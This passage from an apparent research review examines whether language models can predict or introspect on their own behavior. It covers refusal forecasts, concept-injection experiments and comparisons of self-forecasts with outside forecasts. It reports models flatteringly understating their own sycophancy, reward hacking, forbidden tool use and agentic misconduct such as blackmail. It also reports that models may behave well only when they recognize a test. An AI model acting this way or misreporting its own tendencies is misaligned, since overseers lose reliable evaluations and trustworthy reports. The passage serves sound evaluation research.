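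A company's ordinary usage statistics are not enough for such checks. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) points out that clicks, retention and completed tasks show whether a system meets the company's goals, but not whether it helps users verify its answers or who has to repair its mistakes. Finding out whether a model is as honest in use as it was in a test requires measuring its honesty in both.

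Even a very realistic simulation will probably miss rare failures. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of including at least one. To find failures that rare, evaluators still need tests that deliberately create the dangerous situation, even though a model may more easily recognize that it is being tested.

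## Whether models have privileged access to their own behavior

A model that correctly forecasts its own behavior may have information that nobody else has, or it may be reasoning its way to a forecast that any informed outsider could make. Only the first case is privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates such access with hunger, since people know whether they are hungry without watching what they do. To find out whether models have anything similar, researchers have to compare the models' self-predictions with an outsider's predictions.

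### Predicting refusals

*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) shows why that comparison is needed but does not make it. Gondil wrote or collected 300 requests on sensitive topics such as weapons and fraud, each in three wordings. Four models predicted whether they would refuse each one, then received the request itself in a new session. An automated classifier recorded whether they refused.

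| Model | Accuracy, all requests | Requests it usually answered | Requests it usually refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 77.8% | 78.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 66.0% | 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 55.6% | 66.7% |

The last two columns cover only requests near the boundary, where a model refused some wordings and answered others. Accuracy fell sharply there, but much of the fall was unavoidable. If a model refuses one wording out of three, a forecaster who always predicts its usual response to that request will be right only 67% of the time. The Claude models did slightly better than that.

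Llama's main problem was that it predicted refusal far too often, although it distinguished the requests it would refuse from those it would answer about as well as the Claude models did. Even when it gave its highest confidence rating, it was right only 76.3% of the time, compared with 98.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Gondil interprets the results as evidence of introspective awareness, but no outsider tried to predict the same refusals. The study's own labels, which sorted the requests beforehand into five levels of harm, can serve as a crude outside predictor. The models refused 0.3% of "borderline" requests and 57% of "likely harmful" ones, which made up a sixth of the total. If they answered everything at the two safest levels and refused everything at the most harmful level, a rule that predicts refusal for the top two levels would be right about 93% of the time. The rule uses no information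 about any particular model, yet only Claude Sonnet 4.5's predictions about itself were clearly more accurate. Models can evidently predict most of their refusals, but someone who can recognize a harmful request may be able to do so too.

### Training an outsider to compete

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, introduced the design on which much of the later work builds. They gave the outsider as many examples of the model's behavior as the model itself received. With Llama 3.1 70B as the model to be predicted, the experiment went as follows:

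1. The researchers gave Llama short prompts, such as a list of animals to continue, and recorded a property of each answer, such as its second letter.
2. They trained Llama on about 30,000 questions about its own behavior. Each described a prompt and asked, for instance, what the second letter of Llama's answer would be.
3. They trained GPT-4o on the same number and mix of questions about Llama's behavior.
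4. They tested both models on six sets of prompts that neither had seen in training. The properties were the same as before, and neither model could write out any reasoning first.

They then swapped the roles. Asking for a property of the answer mattered because a model asked for the answer itself could ignore the question and respond to the prompt.

| Behavior to be predicted | Model predicting itself | Other model predicting it |
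|---|---|---|
| Llama's short answers | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o's short answers | 49.4% | 36.6% |
| Llama's sycophancy | 74.5% | 76.5% |

On short answers, each model predicted itself better than the other model did. A difference in general ability can't explain this, since it would favor the same model both times. A shortage of training examples probably doesn't explain it either, because GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama leveled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. But the models needed to be trained to predict themselves. Before training, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 32.6% of the time, about the same as if it had always guessed the most common answer. The weaker GPT-3.5 ended up only 0.8 percentage points more accurate about itself than the other model predicting it.

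Another experiment tested whether the models had only memorized facts about themselves. Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o model they had trained to predict its own behavior and trained it further on 1,000 answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The further training changed how the model answered other prompts, but included no questions about its own behavior. On prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7% of the time. This accuracy is modest, but a model relying on memorized facts would have predicted its old behavior more often than its new behavior.

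The researchers suggest that the models use self-simulation, meaning that a model internally works out how its answer would begin and then reads off the property in question. This would explain why the method failed on longer tasks, since a model can't work out a whole movie review internally before giving a one-word prediction. Models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when asked to predict the sentiment of a review they would write, the name of a story's main character or the length of a reply. The training also didn't consistently improve performance on other tests of self-knowledge.

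The sycophancy result is the most relevant to values. The models had to predict whether a hint or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" would change Llama's answer. Both did much better than the 50% they could get by guessing, so Llama's behavior was fairly predictable, but Llama predicted it no better than the other model did.

### What later comparisons found

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the evidence on privileged access as mixed. One negative result comes from using the same design on more natural behavior. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an AI investigator search models' replies, mostly to real users' prompts, for unexpected behavior, then edit the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. When the investigator renamed the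 function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether such edits would change their own behavior, and also trained each to predict the other's behavior using the same kind of data. In both cases, the outside model did as well as the model itself. These are small models, and GPT-3.5's weak result suggests that an advantage may appear only in more capable ones. But a much larger Qwen model, trained on investigations of its own behavior, also did no better than an outside model. Claude Opus 4.8 predicted the effects of the edits about equally well after only reading the transcript.

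Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, scored self-predictions by how far they improved on a simple rule, because a model whose answers change in only 5% of cases can be right 95% of the time by always predicting no change. Current models did better than such rules overall, but still made basic mistakes. For example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both predicted that a misleading statement added to a math problem would not change their answer, but it changed GPT-5.5's answer in nine of ten trials and Gemini's in all ten. Training improved self-prediction in three families of models, but comparisons between models gave no consistent evidence that the improvement came from privileged access.

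Other studies do find an advantage. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested ten models without training them to predict themselves. The tasks included predicting a particular word of a model's reply and which of two actions it would choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it. Across the tasks, models generally predicted their own behavior better than other models predicted it (p = 0.021). The dilemmas bear more directly on values than most tasks in this literature, but each prediction covered only one choice between two given options.

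Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested explanations instead of forecasts. A model judged, for instance, whether a patient had heart disease and explained its answer. Other models then predicted what it would say about a slightly different patient, with and without the explanation. To measure the benefit, the researchers divided the gain in accuracy by the largest possible gain:

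benefit = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 85%, it removes a quarter of the errors, so the benefit is 0.05 / 0.20 = 25%.

The researchers then replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 models, their own explanations removed 35.9% of the errors, and the other models' explanations removed 31.7%. The advantage of a model's own explanations ranged from 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points across five families. This suggests that models have some information about their decisions that other models lack, but most of the benefit came from having any plausible explanation. Part of the advantage may come from reasoning that the model had written and the other models had not seen, though the Gemma models, which do no such reasoning, also had an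 advantage.

Explanations were least useful on moral dilemmas, where they removed only 6% of the errors. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. Anyone relying on its explanation would have predicted that it would let the car continue into the women.

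An outside analyst can predict a model's behavior better than the model itself can. Blandfort and Pawar gave models and an outside analyst the same record of a model's past behavior, and the analyst forecast its behavior in other situations more accurately.

### How similarity can look like self-knowledge

A model's self-reports might fit its own behavior better than other models' behavior simply because no other model resembles it as closely. If we ask someone from Glasgow whether a phrase sounds natural, the answer will probably fit that person's own speech better than a Texan's speech, but it will also fit the speech of a sibling who grew up in the same house. The fit comes from a shared dialect, so comparing the Glaswegian only with the Texan would exaggerate the Glaswegian's self-knowledge.

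In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) compared models to close relatives as well as distant ones. They tested 21 open models from four families, with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. Some were nearly identical because they were versions of the same model trained from different random starting points.

The researchers used pairs of sentences that differed in one feature, making one grammatical and the other ungrammatical. They measured how much more probability each model assigned to one sentence than the other, and asked it questions such as which was the better English sentence. They then correlated each model's stated preferences with its own probabilities and with those of every other model. If models have privileged access, a model's stated preferences should match its own probabilities more closely than its similarity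 to other models would predict.

The researchers found no such advantage. On the 294 pairs that divided the models, a model's statements matched its own probabilities no better than those of a near-identical model, and only slightly better than those of unrelated models. After the researchers accounted for how similar the models' probabilities were, a model's statements matched its own probabilities, if anything, less well than expected.

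In a second experiment, the models chose between two possible next words. Some of the texts were nonsense, so the models could not agree merely by knowing the right answer. Again, the models had no advantage in reporting their own preferences.

This is a strong test of whether similarity explains a good fit, but the models' statements about grammar correlated only weakly with their own probabilities, never above 0.25, so there was little self-knowledge for the comparison to detect. Song and colleagues also did not train the models to report on themselves, and they acknowledge that larger or commercial models might do better.

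Their criticism still applies to much of the positive evidence. Binder's outsiders were different models from the ones they predicted, and Mayne's came from different families. An outsider that behaves differently from its target may have trouble learning to predict it, even from thousands of examples. A near-copy of the target would make a fairer outsider.

This objection applies less to Binder's test with changed behavior, because the model was nearly the same before and after the extra training, yet its forecasts moved toward the new behavior. But no other model received the same extra training for comparison. The objection makes Karvonen's negative result more convincing. Qwen and Llama come from different developers, so their dissimilarity should have given each model an advantage in predicting itself, but neither had one.

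### Reading one's own temperature

A self-report can also be correct because the model relied on public evidence that anyone else could read. In an earlier study, Comşa and Shanahan asked a model to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its sampling temperature was high or low. They counted a correct answer as a simple kind of introspection, provided the temperature had helped cause the answer.

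Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object with an analogy. Suppose someone takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can then say correctly whether they have a fever, but they know it from the thermometer, not from sensing it. The researchers propose a stricter definition, under which introspection must be more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

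Researchers asked four GPT and Gemini models to write a factual, plain or "crazy" sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, even when the real setting was the opposite. The researchers then showed each model's prompts and sentences to the other models. Models judging their own temperature were no more accurate than the other models, and neither group did better than chance.

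The negative result is unsurprising, because temperature is applied to the probabilities after the network has computed them. The network never receives the setting and can only infer it from the words already chosen. The experiment shows how a style of writing can be mistaken for an internal state, but it is weak evidence about whether models can detect states that do exist inside the network.

### Noticing a change to activations

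*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested directly whether models can notice their own internal states, using concept injection. The researcher records the activation pattern for a concept, such as "bread", and adds it to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation. The researcher tells the model that someone may have injected a thought and asks whether it notices one. Nothing in the text reveals the concept, and the researcher knows the right answer.

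With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the injected concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own words. The same injections did not make it more often answer "yes" to unrelated questions.

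Lindsey stresses that the models still usually failed. After an injection of "ocean", for example, the model denied noticing anything and added that the ocean remained calm. The method also puts models in a situation that never arises in ordinary use.

A model's denial may partly reflect its training. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied the same ability in open models. Removing the activation pattern that Gemma-3-27B associates with refusing requests raised its detection rate for injections from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false alarm rate from zero to 7.3%. Post-training may therefore have taught the model to deny internal states that it could to some extent detect. But post-training also seems to create the ability, since the pretrained model reported injections about equally often whether or not there had been one. Detecting an injection and naming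 the injected concept depended on largely separate parts of the network.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that such experiments do not establish introspection in a strong sense. They set two conditions:

- **Privileged access.** The report must depend on internal states in a way that the input alone does not reveal.
- **Second-order computation.** The report must come from a representation about another internal state, such as "my answer was a guess", and not simply from the direct effect of that state.

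An alarm that printed "my activations were altered" whenever activations passed a threshold could be very accurate without meeting the condition of second-order computation. Self-simulation would not meet it either, because a model that works out its answer and reads off the second letter uses information about itself without necessarily representing anything about its own processing.

Some experiments fail to establish even privileged access. In one design that Singh and colleagues re-examined, researchers sort sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, then ask the model to learn the grouping from examples. Simple classifiers given only the input words did as well as the model. When Singh and colleagues made the grouping arbitrary, so that it no longer followed the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy dropped nearly to the level it would reach by always guessing the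 larger group.

Concept injection does establish privileged access, but the researchers argue that a model may notice only that something is unusual, without recognizing that its activations have changed. They tested this with a control called "gaslight", in which the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept and nobody alters its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's basic result, often reported an injected thought in this case too. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, the models still could not reliably distinguish a manipulated prompt from an injected concept.

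The objection is convincing for those models but less certain for Claude, which Singh and colleagues could not test. Lindsey found that Claude models could often copy a sentence correctly while naming a concept injected as they read it. So they could keep some injected concepts separate from the text, though Lindsey did not test them with a misleading prompt like the gaslight one.

For someone who only wants good predictions, privileged access matters more than second-order computation. A model that accurately simulated its own choices could predict them better than any outsider could, whether or not the simulation counted as second-order computation.

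### From a passing state to a value

A model could sense its internal states reliably and still not know its values. An injected concept is active while the model answers a question about it, but a value may have no comparable state to sense when nothing is testing it. If a user calmly asks a model whether it puts accuracy above agreement, the pressure that would make it give in is absent. Similarly, people can notice that they are irritated without learning much about how patient they usually are.

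To describe its values correctly, a model would need information about what it does across many situations. It could try to simulate its choices in a range of cases and combine the results. The failures on long replies and the tie on sycophancy are evidence against this in the models that Binder and colleagues tested, although today's models are far more capable and can reason at length before they answer. Training might instead leave a model with usable knowledge of its own tendencies, so that it doesn't have to simulate anything. Researchers can check for this knowledge by training a preference into a model and then asking the model about it.

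## Models' self-predictions compared with outside predictions

Asking a model how it would behave is useful only if the answer adds to what a developer could learn without asking. Blandfort and Pawar made the most direct comparison so far between models' predictions of their own behavior and outside predictions of the same behavior. It covered nine evaluations, including their exam test, in which Llama predicted that it would never give up a correct answer.

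### How the comparison works

Each evaluation divides a behavior into situations and measures how often a model shows the behavior in each one.

| Evaluation | Measured behavior | Situations in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| DiscrimEval | Deciding a loan, job or parole case differently depending on the person's demographic group | 33 |
| PropensityBench | Using a forbidden tool under growing pressure | 10 |
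| Capability | Answering exam questions correctly | 23 |
| Sycophancy | Giving up a correct exam answer when the user disagrees | 23 |
| Reward hacking | Choosing an answer it believes is wrong because it earns more points | 23 |
| τ²-bench, policy | Making a booking change that the airline's rules forbid | 7 |
| τ²-bench, transfer | Handing the airline's customer over to a human | 7 |
| MASK | Asserting something it doesn't believe, under pressure | 9 |
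| Agentic misalignment | Blackmailing, leaking secrets or letting someone die when its goals are threatened | 24 |

Six of the study's 12 model entries are small or mid-size models. The other six are Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without written reasoning. The 15 prediction methods differ in what information the forecaster gets, whose behavior the question is about, and whether the question asks for a rate or a choice. Models gave their forecasts in separate queries from the behavioral tests, unlike in the shared sessions that Kocielnik and colleagues studied.

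In the sycophancy test, Llama based its forecast about itself on a description of the situation. The researchers compared that forecast with three alternatives:

1. They asked the same question about a capable AI assistant in general.
2. They showed Llama the actual exam questions and the user's objections, asked for a forecast on each, and averaged the forecasts by subject.
3. They averaged the other models' measured rates in each subject, without asking Llama anything.

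Llama answered 0% to the generic question too. Its forecasts based on the actual exam questions had a correlation of 0.20 with its behavior, lower than the 0.37 correlation between the other models' average behavior and Llama's.

Blandfort and Pawar chose the settings for each method on one set of situations and scored the methods once on another, to avoid picking whichever method happened to fit. They did not use the agentic misalignment scenarios to choose settings. Before the final scoring, they also wrote down 13 expected results. Nine held, one held partly and three failed.

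### Which forecasts tracked behavior

The 12 entries and nine evaluations make 108 pairs, of which 93 had enough reliable variation to score. The table shows average results for the main methods. A negative bias means the forecasts were too low.

| Source of the forecast | Information used | Average correlation | Average bias, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, about itself | Description | 0.04 | −19 |
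| Model, about AI agents in general | Description | 0.16 | −7 |
| Model, about itself | Its rates in other situations | 0.19 | |
| Outside analyst | The same rates | 0.28 | |
| Model, about itself | Exact test items | 0.24 | −9 |
| Model, about AI agents in general | Exact test items | 0.28 | −2 |
| Other models, about themselves | Exact test items | 0.35 | −8 |
| Model's behavior in new scenarios | Description | 0.14 | −11 |
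| Other models' behavior | Their measured rates | 0.53 | −1 |

More information improved the models' self-predictions, but even when the models had the exact items, the typical correlation was only 27% of its noise ceiling. The averages are much more reliable than the individual results, because a single correlation must exceed about 0.41 across 23 situations, or about 0.75 across seven, to be distinguishable from chance.

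One method was to name two conflicting values and ask the model in how many cases out of 100 it would put the first above the second. The answers had a correlation of only 0.09 with behavior. Asking the model in which of two situations it was more likely to act gave a higher correlation, 0.22, perhaps because a model can answer this without admitting to any particular rate of misbehavior.

The weak self-reports were consistent rather than random. When Blandfort and Pawar repeated the questions, the two halves of a model's answers had a correlation of 0.8 to 0.95. They also tried a survey technique for sensitive subjects, in which the respondent says how many behaviors on a list apply but not which ones. On four evaluations with the six smaller models, its average correlation with behavior was zero.

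The analyst was Claude Sonnet 4, which saw the model's name and its rates in other situations. Sonnet 4 predicted better than the models did (0.28 against 0.19), but this could simply be because it is better at reading such records. To test this, the researchers had each of the six smaller models make forecasts from its own record and from those of the other five. The forecasts correlated with behavior at 0.24 when a model read its own record and at 0.25 when it read another model's. The records were informative, but having produced the behavior did not help a model interpret them.

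Observing a model's behavior did not always predict its results better than asking it. For the forecasts from new scenarios, another model wrote scenarios based on the description, and the researchers measured what the tested model did in them. The average correlation was only 0.14, although this method did best of all on agentic misalignment, at 0.56. The researchers expected better results when the scenario writer saw the real test items, but the overall correlation was 0.11, and it fell to 0.27 for agentic misalignment, where the writer copied the form of an email inbox without recreating the pressure that led models to act harmfully. In one of the original scenarios, some models let a person die in most runs, but models behaved well in nearly all the imitations of it. A behavioral test can fail in the same way if it looks like the real situation but leaves out what makes the model misbehave.

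The highest correlation, 0.53, came from other models' behavior in the same test situations. This information is available only after someone has run the test on several models, so it can't be used for untested situations. Blandfort and Pawar therefore use 0.53 to estimate how much of a model's behavior other models share, rather than as a standard that self-predictions must beat.

### How much there is for a model to know

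If all models find the same situations difficult, a model needs no knowledge of itself to forecast its behavior. Let *r* be the correlation between a model's measured rates and the average of other models' rates, and let *c* be the noise ceiling. Then:

model-specific share = 1 − (*r*/*c*)²

The square of *c* is the share of variation in the measured rates that is real rather than noise, and the square of *r* is the share that other models' behavior accounts for. For example, if *r* is 0.60 and *c* is 0.90, other models' behavior accounts for 0.36/0.81, or 44%, of the real variation, and the remaining 56% is specific to the model.

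A failure to find self-knowledge is weak evidence against it when this share is close to zero, because even perfect self-knowledge would predict barely better than other models' results do. It is much stronger evidence when the share is large. The table compares the share with the average correlation for three kinds of forecast, all made from the exact test items.

| Evaluation | Model-specific share | Model about itself | Model about AI in general | Others about themselves |
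|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, policy | 0.97 | 0.11 | −0.09 | 0.24 |
| DiscrimEval | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| τ²-bench, transfer | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| PropensityBench | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Reward hacking | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Capability | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.62 |

On both airline tests, where much of the behavior is specific to each model, answers to questions about "you" predicted behavior better than answers to the generic question, by 0.20. Other models' answers about themselves predicted the behavior about as well or better, so the difference more likely comes from the wording, or from chance given only seven situations per test, than from self-knowledge.

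DiscrimEval gives a firmer negative result. It has 33 situations and a large model-specific share, and the model saw everything that defined each decision. In the airline tests and PropensityBench, the model saw only the start of a long interaction, so a poor forecast may mean that the rest of the interaction was hard to predict.

The shares are rough estimates. They depend on which models are compared, and adding a close relative of the tested model would probably reduce them. Noise in the other models' rates lowers *r* and makes the share look larger. A model may also be unable to report some of the model-specific variation, even when that variation is stable.

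### Whose behavior the forecasts describe

The average of other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behavior better than its own answers did (0.35 against 0.24). Averaging cancels some individual errors, which gave the other models' answers an advantage.

A fairer test compares a model's forecasts with the behavior of one model at a time, either itself or another. If models have self-knowledge, their forecasts should fit their own behavior best. In Blandfort and Pawar's final test, forecasts made from the exact items correlated at 0.27 with the forecaster's own behavior and at 0.25 with other models' behavior, a self-advantage of 0.02. In the earlier set of situations, the self-advantage was much larger on PropensityBench (0.21) and Capability (0.17), but in the final test it fell to −0.11 and 0.03 respectively. The two earlier advantages were probably due to chance, and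 without the final test the study might have reported them as self-knowledge.

The researchers also asked the six smaller models to forecast one another's exam accuracy by name, from a description alone. Llama 3.3's forecasts of its own accuracy across subjects correlated with the results at 0.07, while the other five models' forecasts of Llama's accuracy correlated at 0.29 to 0.50. Across all six models, the correlation was almost the same when models forecast their own accuracy (0.16) as when they forecast other models' accuracy (0.15).

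When the models saw the actual exam questions, a model's forecasts about another named model fitted the forecaster's own accuracy (0.28) better than the named model's (0.21). Reading a question seems to start the process of answering it, and the result affects the forecast, whichever model the forecast is about. The forecaster therefore seems to use information about itself without labeling it as such. This finding comes from the earlier set of situations, and the self-advantage on exam accuracy found in that set later failed to replicate.

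A model asked the generic question, about AI agents in general, might imagine itself in the situation and report what it would do itself, particularly if the description says "you". Blandfort and Pawar therefore rewrote the descriptions in the third person. With the exact items, forecasts about the model itself and about AI in general correlated with behavior almost equally, at 0.37 and 0.38. With descriptions alone, the correlations were 0.07 and 0.06, so the generic question lost the advantage it had shown in the original wording. The evidence suggests that asking about "you" does not give a more accurate ordering, but the generic question is not reliably better.

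Self-predictions may still add something to an outside forecast. After controlling for other models' behavior, the partial correlation was 0.04 for self-reports from a description (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.14) and 0.12 for self-predictions from the exact items (0.05 to 0.20). Self-predictions from the exact items therefore explain between 1% and 2% of the variation that other models' behavior leaves unexplained. Most of this effect came from DiscrimEval and sycophancy, and only the DiscrimEval result had been predicted in writing beforehand. In the earlier set of situations, combining self-predictions with other models' behavior did about as well as using other models' behavior alone.

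### The flattering shift

Asking about "you" changed the level of the forecasts but did not improve their ordering. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, forecasts from a description were 15 points lower for "you" than for AI agents in general (confidence interval 11 to 19). Forecasts from the exact items were 9 points lower. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, models forecast 7 points more for themselves than for AI in general. The shift therefore follows what sounds good, not just a tendency to give low numbers. Epley and Dunning found a similar gap between people's forecasts of their own generosity and of other people's.

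Asking about "you" also seems to change the kind of answer models give. They often state a rule, such as that they would not do it, and give 0%. When asked about AI agents, the same models more often estimate a frequency. In one comparison that changed only the subject of the question, 72% of answers about "you" were exactly zero, compared with 49% of answers to the generic question.

A clearer question can make a model's self-prediction worse. When Blandfort and Pawar asked Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite about reward hacking in broad terms, its forecasts averaged 75%. When they explained that the behavior was choosing a wrong answer for points, its forecast fell to zero. A developer who spells out the misconduct may get a less informative answer than one who describes the situation neutrally.

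Forecasts about "you" are lower than generic ones but sometimes more accurate. On reward hacking, the description-based forecasts about "you" were only 2 points too low on average, while the generic ones were 31 points too high. Across all the evaluations, the generic question removed much of the systematic understatement because its errors ran in both directions, but its average error was slightly larger, at 27 points against 25. With the exact items, the average errors were 24 and 23 points.

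The researchers added the comparison of levels after seeing the final results, so it needs confirmation. Andric's altruism study provides some independent support. Of its 24 models, 18 rated their altruism more than 5 points above the rate at which they chose the altruistic option. The largest gap was 33 points, for Grok 4 Fast. But that study had no generic question for comparison.

### Models that never misbehaved

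Correlation doesn't measure whether a model is right when it says it would never do something. In nine of the 15 pairs that Blandfort and Pawar excluded, the model never misbehaved. For example, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 never took the harmful action in the agentic misalignment scenarios, in 480 runs at each reasoning setting. A forecast of 0% would have been exactly right but would not have affected the study's average.

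PropensityBench shows why such a forecast still gives little reassurance. Every model predicted from the description that it would practically never use the forbidden tool. GPT-5.5 never did in the final test, but the models that remained in the comparison used it about 42% of the time on average. Someone with only these self-reports could not have told which models' denials were accurate and which were badly wrong.

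The models with no recorded misbehavior may also have recognized the tests, which could have led them to behave well only there. All nine evaluations are public or use public material, which models may have seen in training. This familiarity can't easily explain the weak self-predictions, because it should make behavior easier to predict.

### Larger models and outdated self-descriptions

Blandfort and Pawar found no clear evidence that more capable models predict their own behavior better. They compared the leading models with the smaller ones on the four evaluations where both groups' behavior varied enough. Self-reports from a description correlated with behavior only 0.02 more strongly in the leading models. The confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 0.17, so a useful improvement remains possible. The researchers had predicted that they could rule out an improvement of 0.05 or more, which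 was one of the three predictions that failed. Across the 12 entries, self-reports tended to be better in models with higher exam accuracy (a correlation of 0.48), but with so few entries, a trend that strong could be due to chance.

Self-predictions from the exact items were also similar in the two groups, at 0.36 for the leading models and 0.32 for the smaller ones. Letting models reason before answering improved self-predictions for two of the three leading models, but it improved their predictions about AI in general more. DeepSeek V4 Pro's correlation rose by 0.19 for predictions about itself and by 0.28 for predictions about AI in general. Reasoning seems to help models work out what an AI assistant would do, but not what is particular to them.

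Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models learn a general picture of AI assistants from text about such assistants and present it in the first person. *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 2026) reports quick experiments on newer models that fit this explanation. Without a system prompt, the latest Claude and OpenAI models identified their family but not their version or size. Recent models also underestimated their abilities. Claude Fable 5.2 and the smaller Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates of their scores on an index of general capability.

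Variengien gave the models web access and let them test themselves with code, but their estimates of their own abilities barely changed. Most of the changes came when a model worked out how recent its training data was and inferred that it must be a later release. The underestimates are easy to explain if the models' self-descriptions come from text about their predecessors, but hard to explain as flattery.

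### Training a model on its own record

If models lack knowledge of their tendencies, developers could try to teach them. Blandfort and Pawar tried this with four models. They chose a tendency that varies between models, which is how much more often a model agrees that it has some trait when "yes" means agreement than when "no" does. They measured each model's answers to many groups of questions, then trained the model to predict the results. A training example showed several questions and asked how many of 100 similar questions the model would answer with "yes". The correct answer was the rate measured for that model.

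Training improved the models' forecasts of their own tendencies, even on groups of questions not used in training. The correlation between forecast and tendency rose from 0.76 to about 0.95 for Gemma-4-31B and from −0.17 to about 0.72 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. But the same weights produce both the forecasts and the behavior, so training on one can change the other. Llama's tendency shifted by an average of 27 points, and its forecasts partly described its behavior before training. Gemma's shifted by only 5 points, so the record of its earlier behavior remained nearly accurate.

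One could measure the changed model and train it on the new record, but that might change its behavior again. Repeating the process works only if training on the record eventually stops changing the behavior it describes. Gemma came close after one round, which suggests that this is possible for some models and tendencies. Anyone who trains a model this way has to measure its behavior again afterward, because its self-predictions may match the training record but not its current behavior.

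Training can also make a model's self-reports look better by making it behave more like other models. On DiscrimEval, the correlation between Llama's self-reports and its behavior rose by 0.22, but the correlation between other models' behavior and Llama's also rose, by 0.13. Greater similarity to other models therefore leaves about 0.09 of Llama's gain unexplained. For Gemma, the unexplained gain was 0.29. Self-reports did not improve consistently on sycophancy or exam accuracy, so the training did not give the models general self-knowledge.

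This part of the study also helps explain why earlier work, such as that of Binder and colleagues, reached more positive conclusions. The models in that work predicted a feature of a single answer, not how often they would do something across many situations. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on 30,000 examples of the easier task, predicting single answers. Llama's accuracy on this task rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the average correlation between its self-reports and its rates of behavior rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. Qwen3-30B's accuracy rose from 34.2% to 70.2%, and its average correlation from 0.13 to 0.20.

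The researchers hypothesize that the network computes something about its next answer while reading the prompt, and that training can teach it to report this. In their view, no single computation contains how often the model behaves a certain way across many situations, so training can only teach it facts about those rates. They did not look inside the models to test this hypothesis.

Forecasts from the exact items could avoid this problem because they average a model's predictions for single items. But training on single answers hardly improved these forecasts for Llama (0.45 to 0.50) or Qwen (0.23 to 0.24), and DeepSeek's became worse. The training covered features such as the second word of a reply, which may be too different from giving in to pressure for the training to help.

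### Evidence from other studies

No independent team appears to have replicated the comparison as of early December 2026. The closest check is an experiment by Karvonen and colleagues, in which an outside model predicted the effects of changing a prompt just as well as the model itself did. But that experiment tested predictions about particular prompts, not rates across situations.

Research on whether models know when their answers are correct offers a parallel to the analyst's success. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether their own and each other's exam answers were right. Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did, probably because Qwen knew more of the answers. This advantage might not help an outsider predict value-laden choices, which may have no right answer.

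Agreement between models can also hide self-knowledge. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict from a model's activations whether it would answer a question correctly. Across all questions, classifiers using another model's activations did about as well, because both models were right or both were wrong on roughly 75% to 80% of them. On factual questions that only one of the two models got right, a model's own activations predicted its correctness better, by about 5 points on the study's accuracy measure. On mathematics questions that only one got right, a model's own activations had no advantage.

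This is a reason to look for self-knowledge where models differ, and Blandfort and Pawar's model-specific share helps identify those differences. It also shows that a model's failure to report something does not prove that the model lacks the information. Ashuach and colleagues read the activations directly and never asked the models, so self-reports may leave out useful signals that a model carries about itself.

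Self-reports may also be better at tracking changes in one model than at distinguishing between situations. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) studied models that became broadly harmful after training on narrow material. The models described themselves as more harmful after that training and as less harmful after further training corrected the behavior. A model could report such changes without being able to identify which situations bring out the harmful behavior. Self-reports are not reliable even for tracking changes, since *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) found that they can fail to match behavior, depending on the training material.

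## Reports on preferences planted by training

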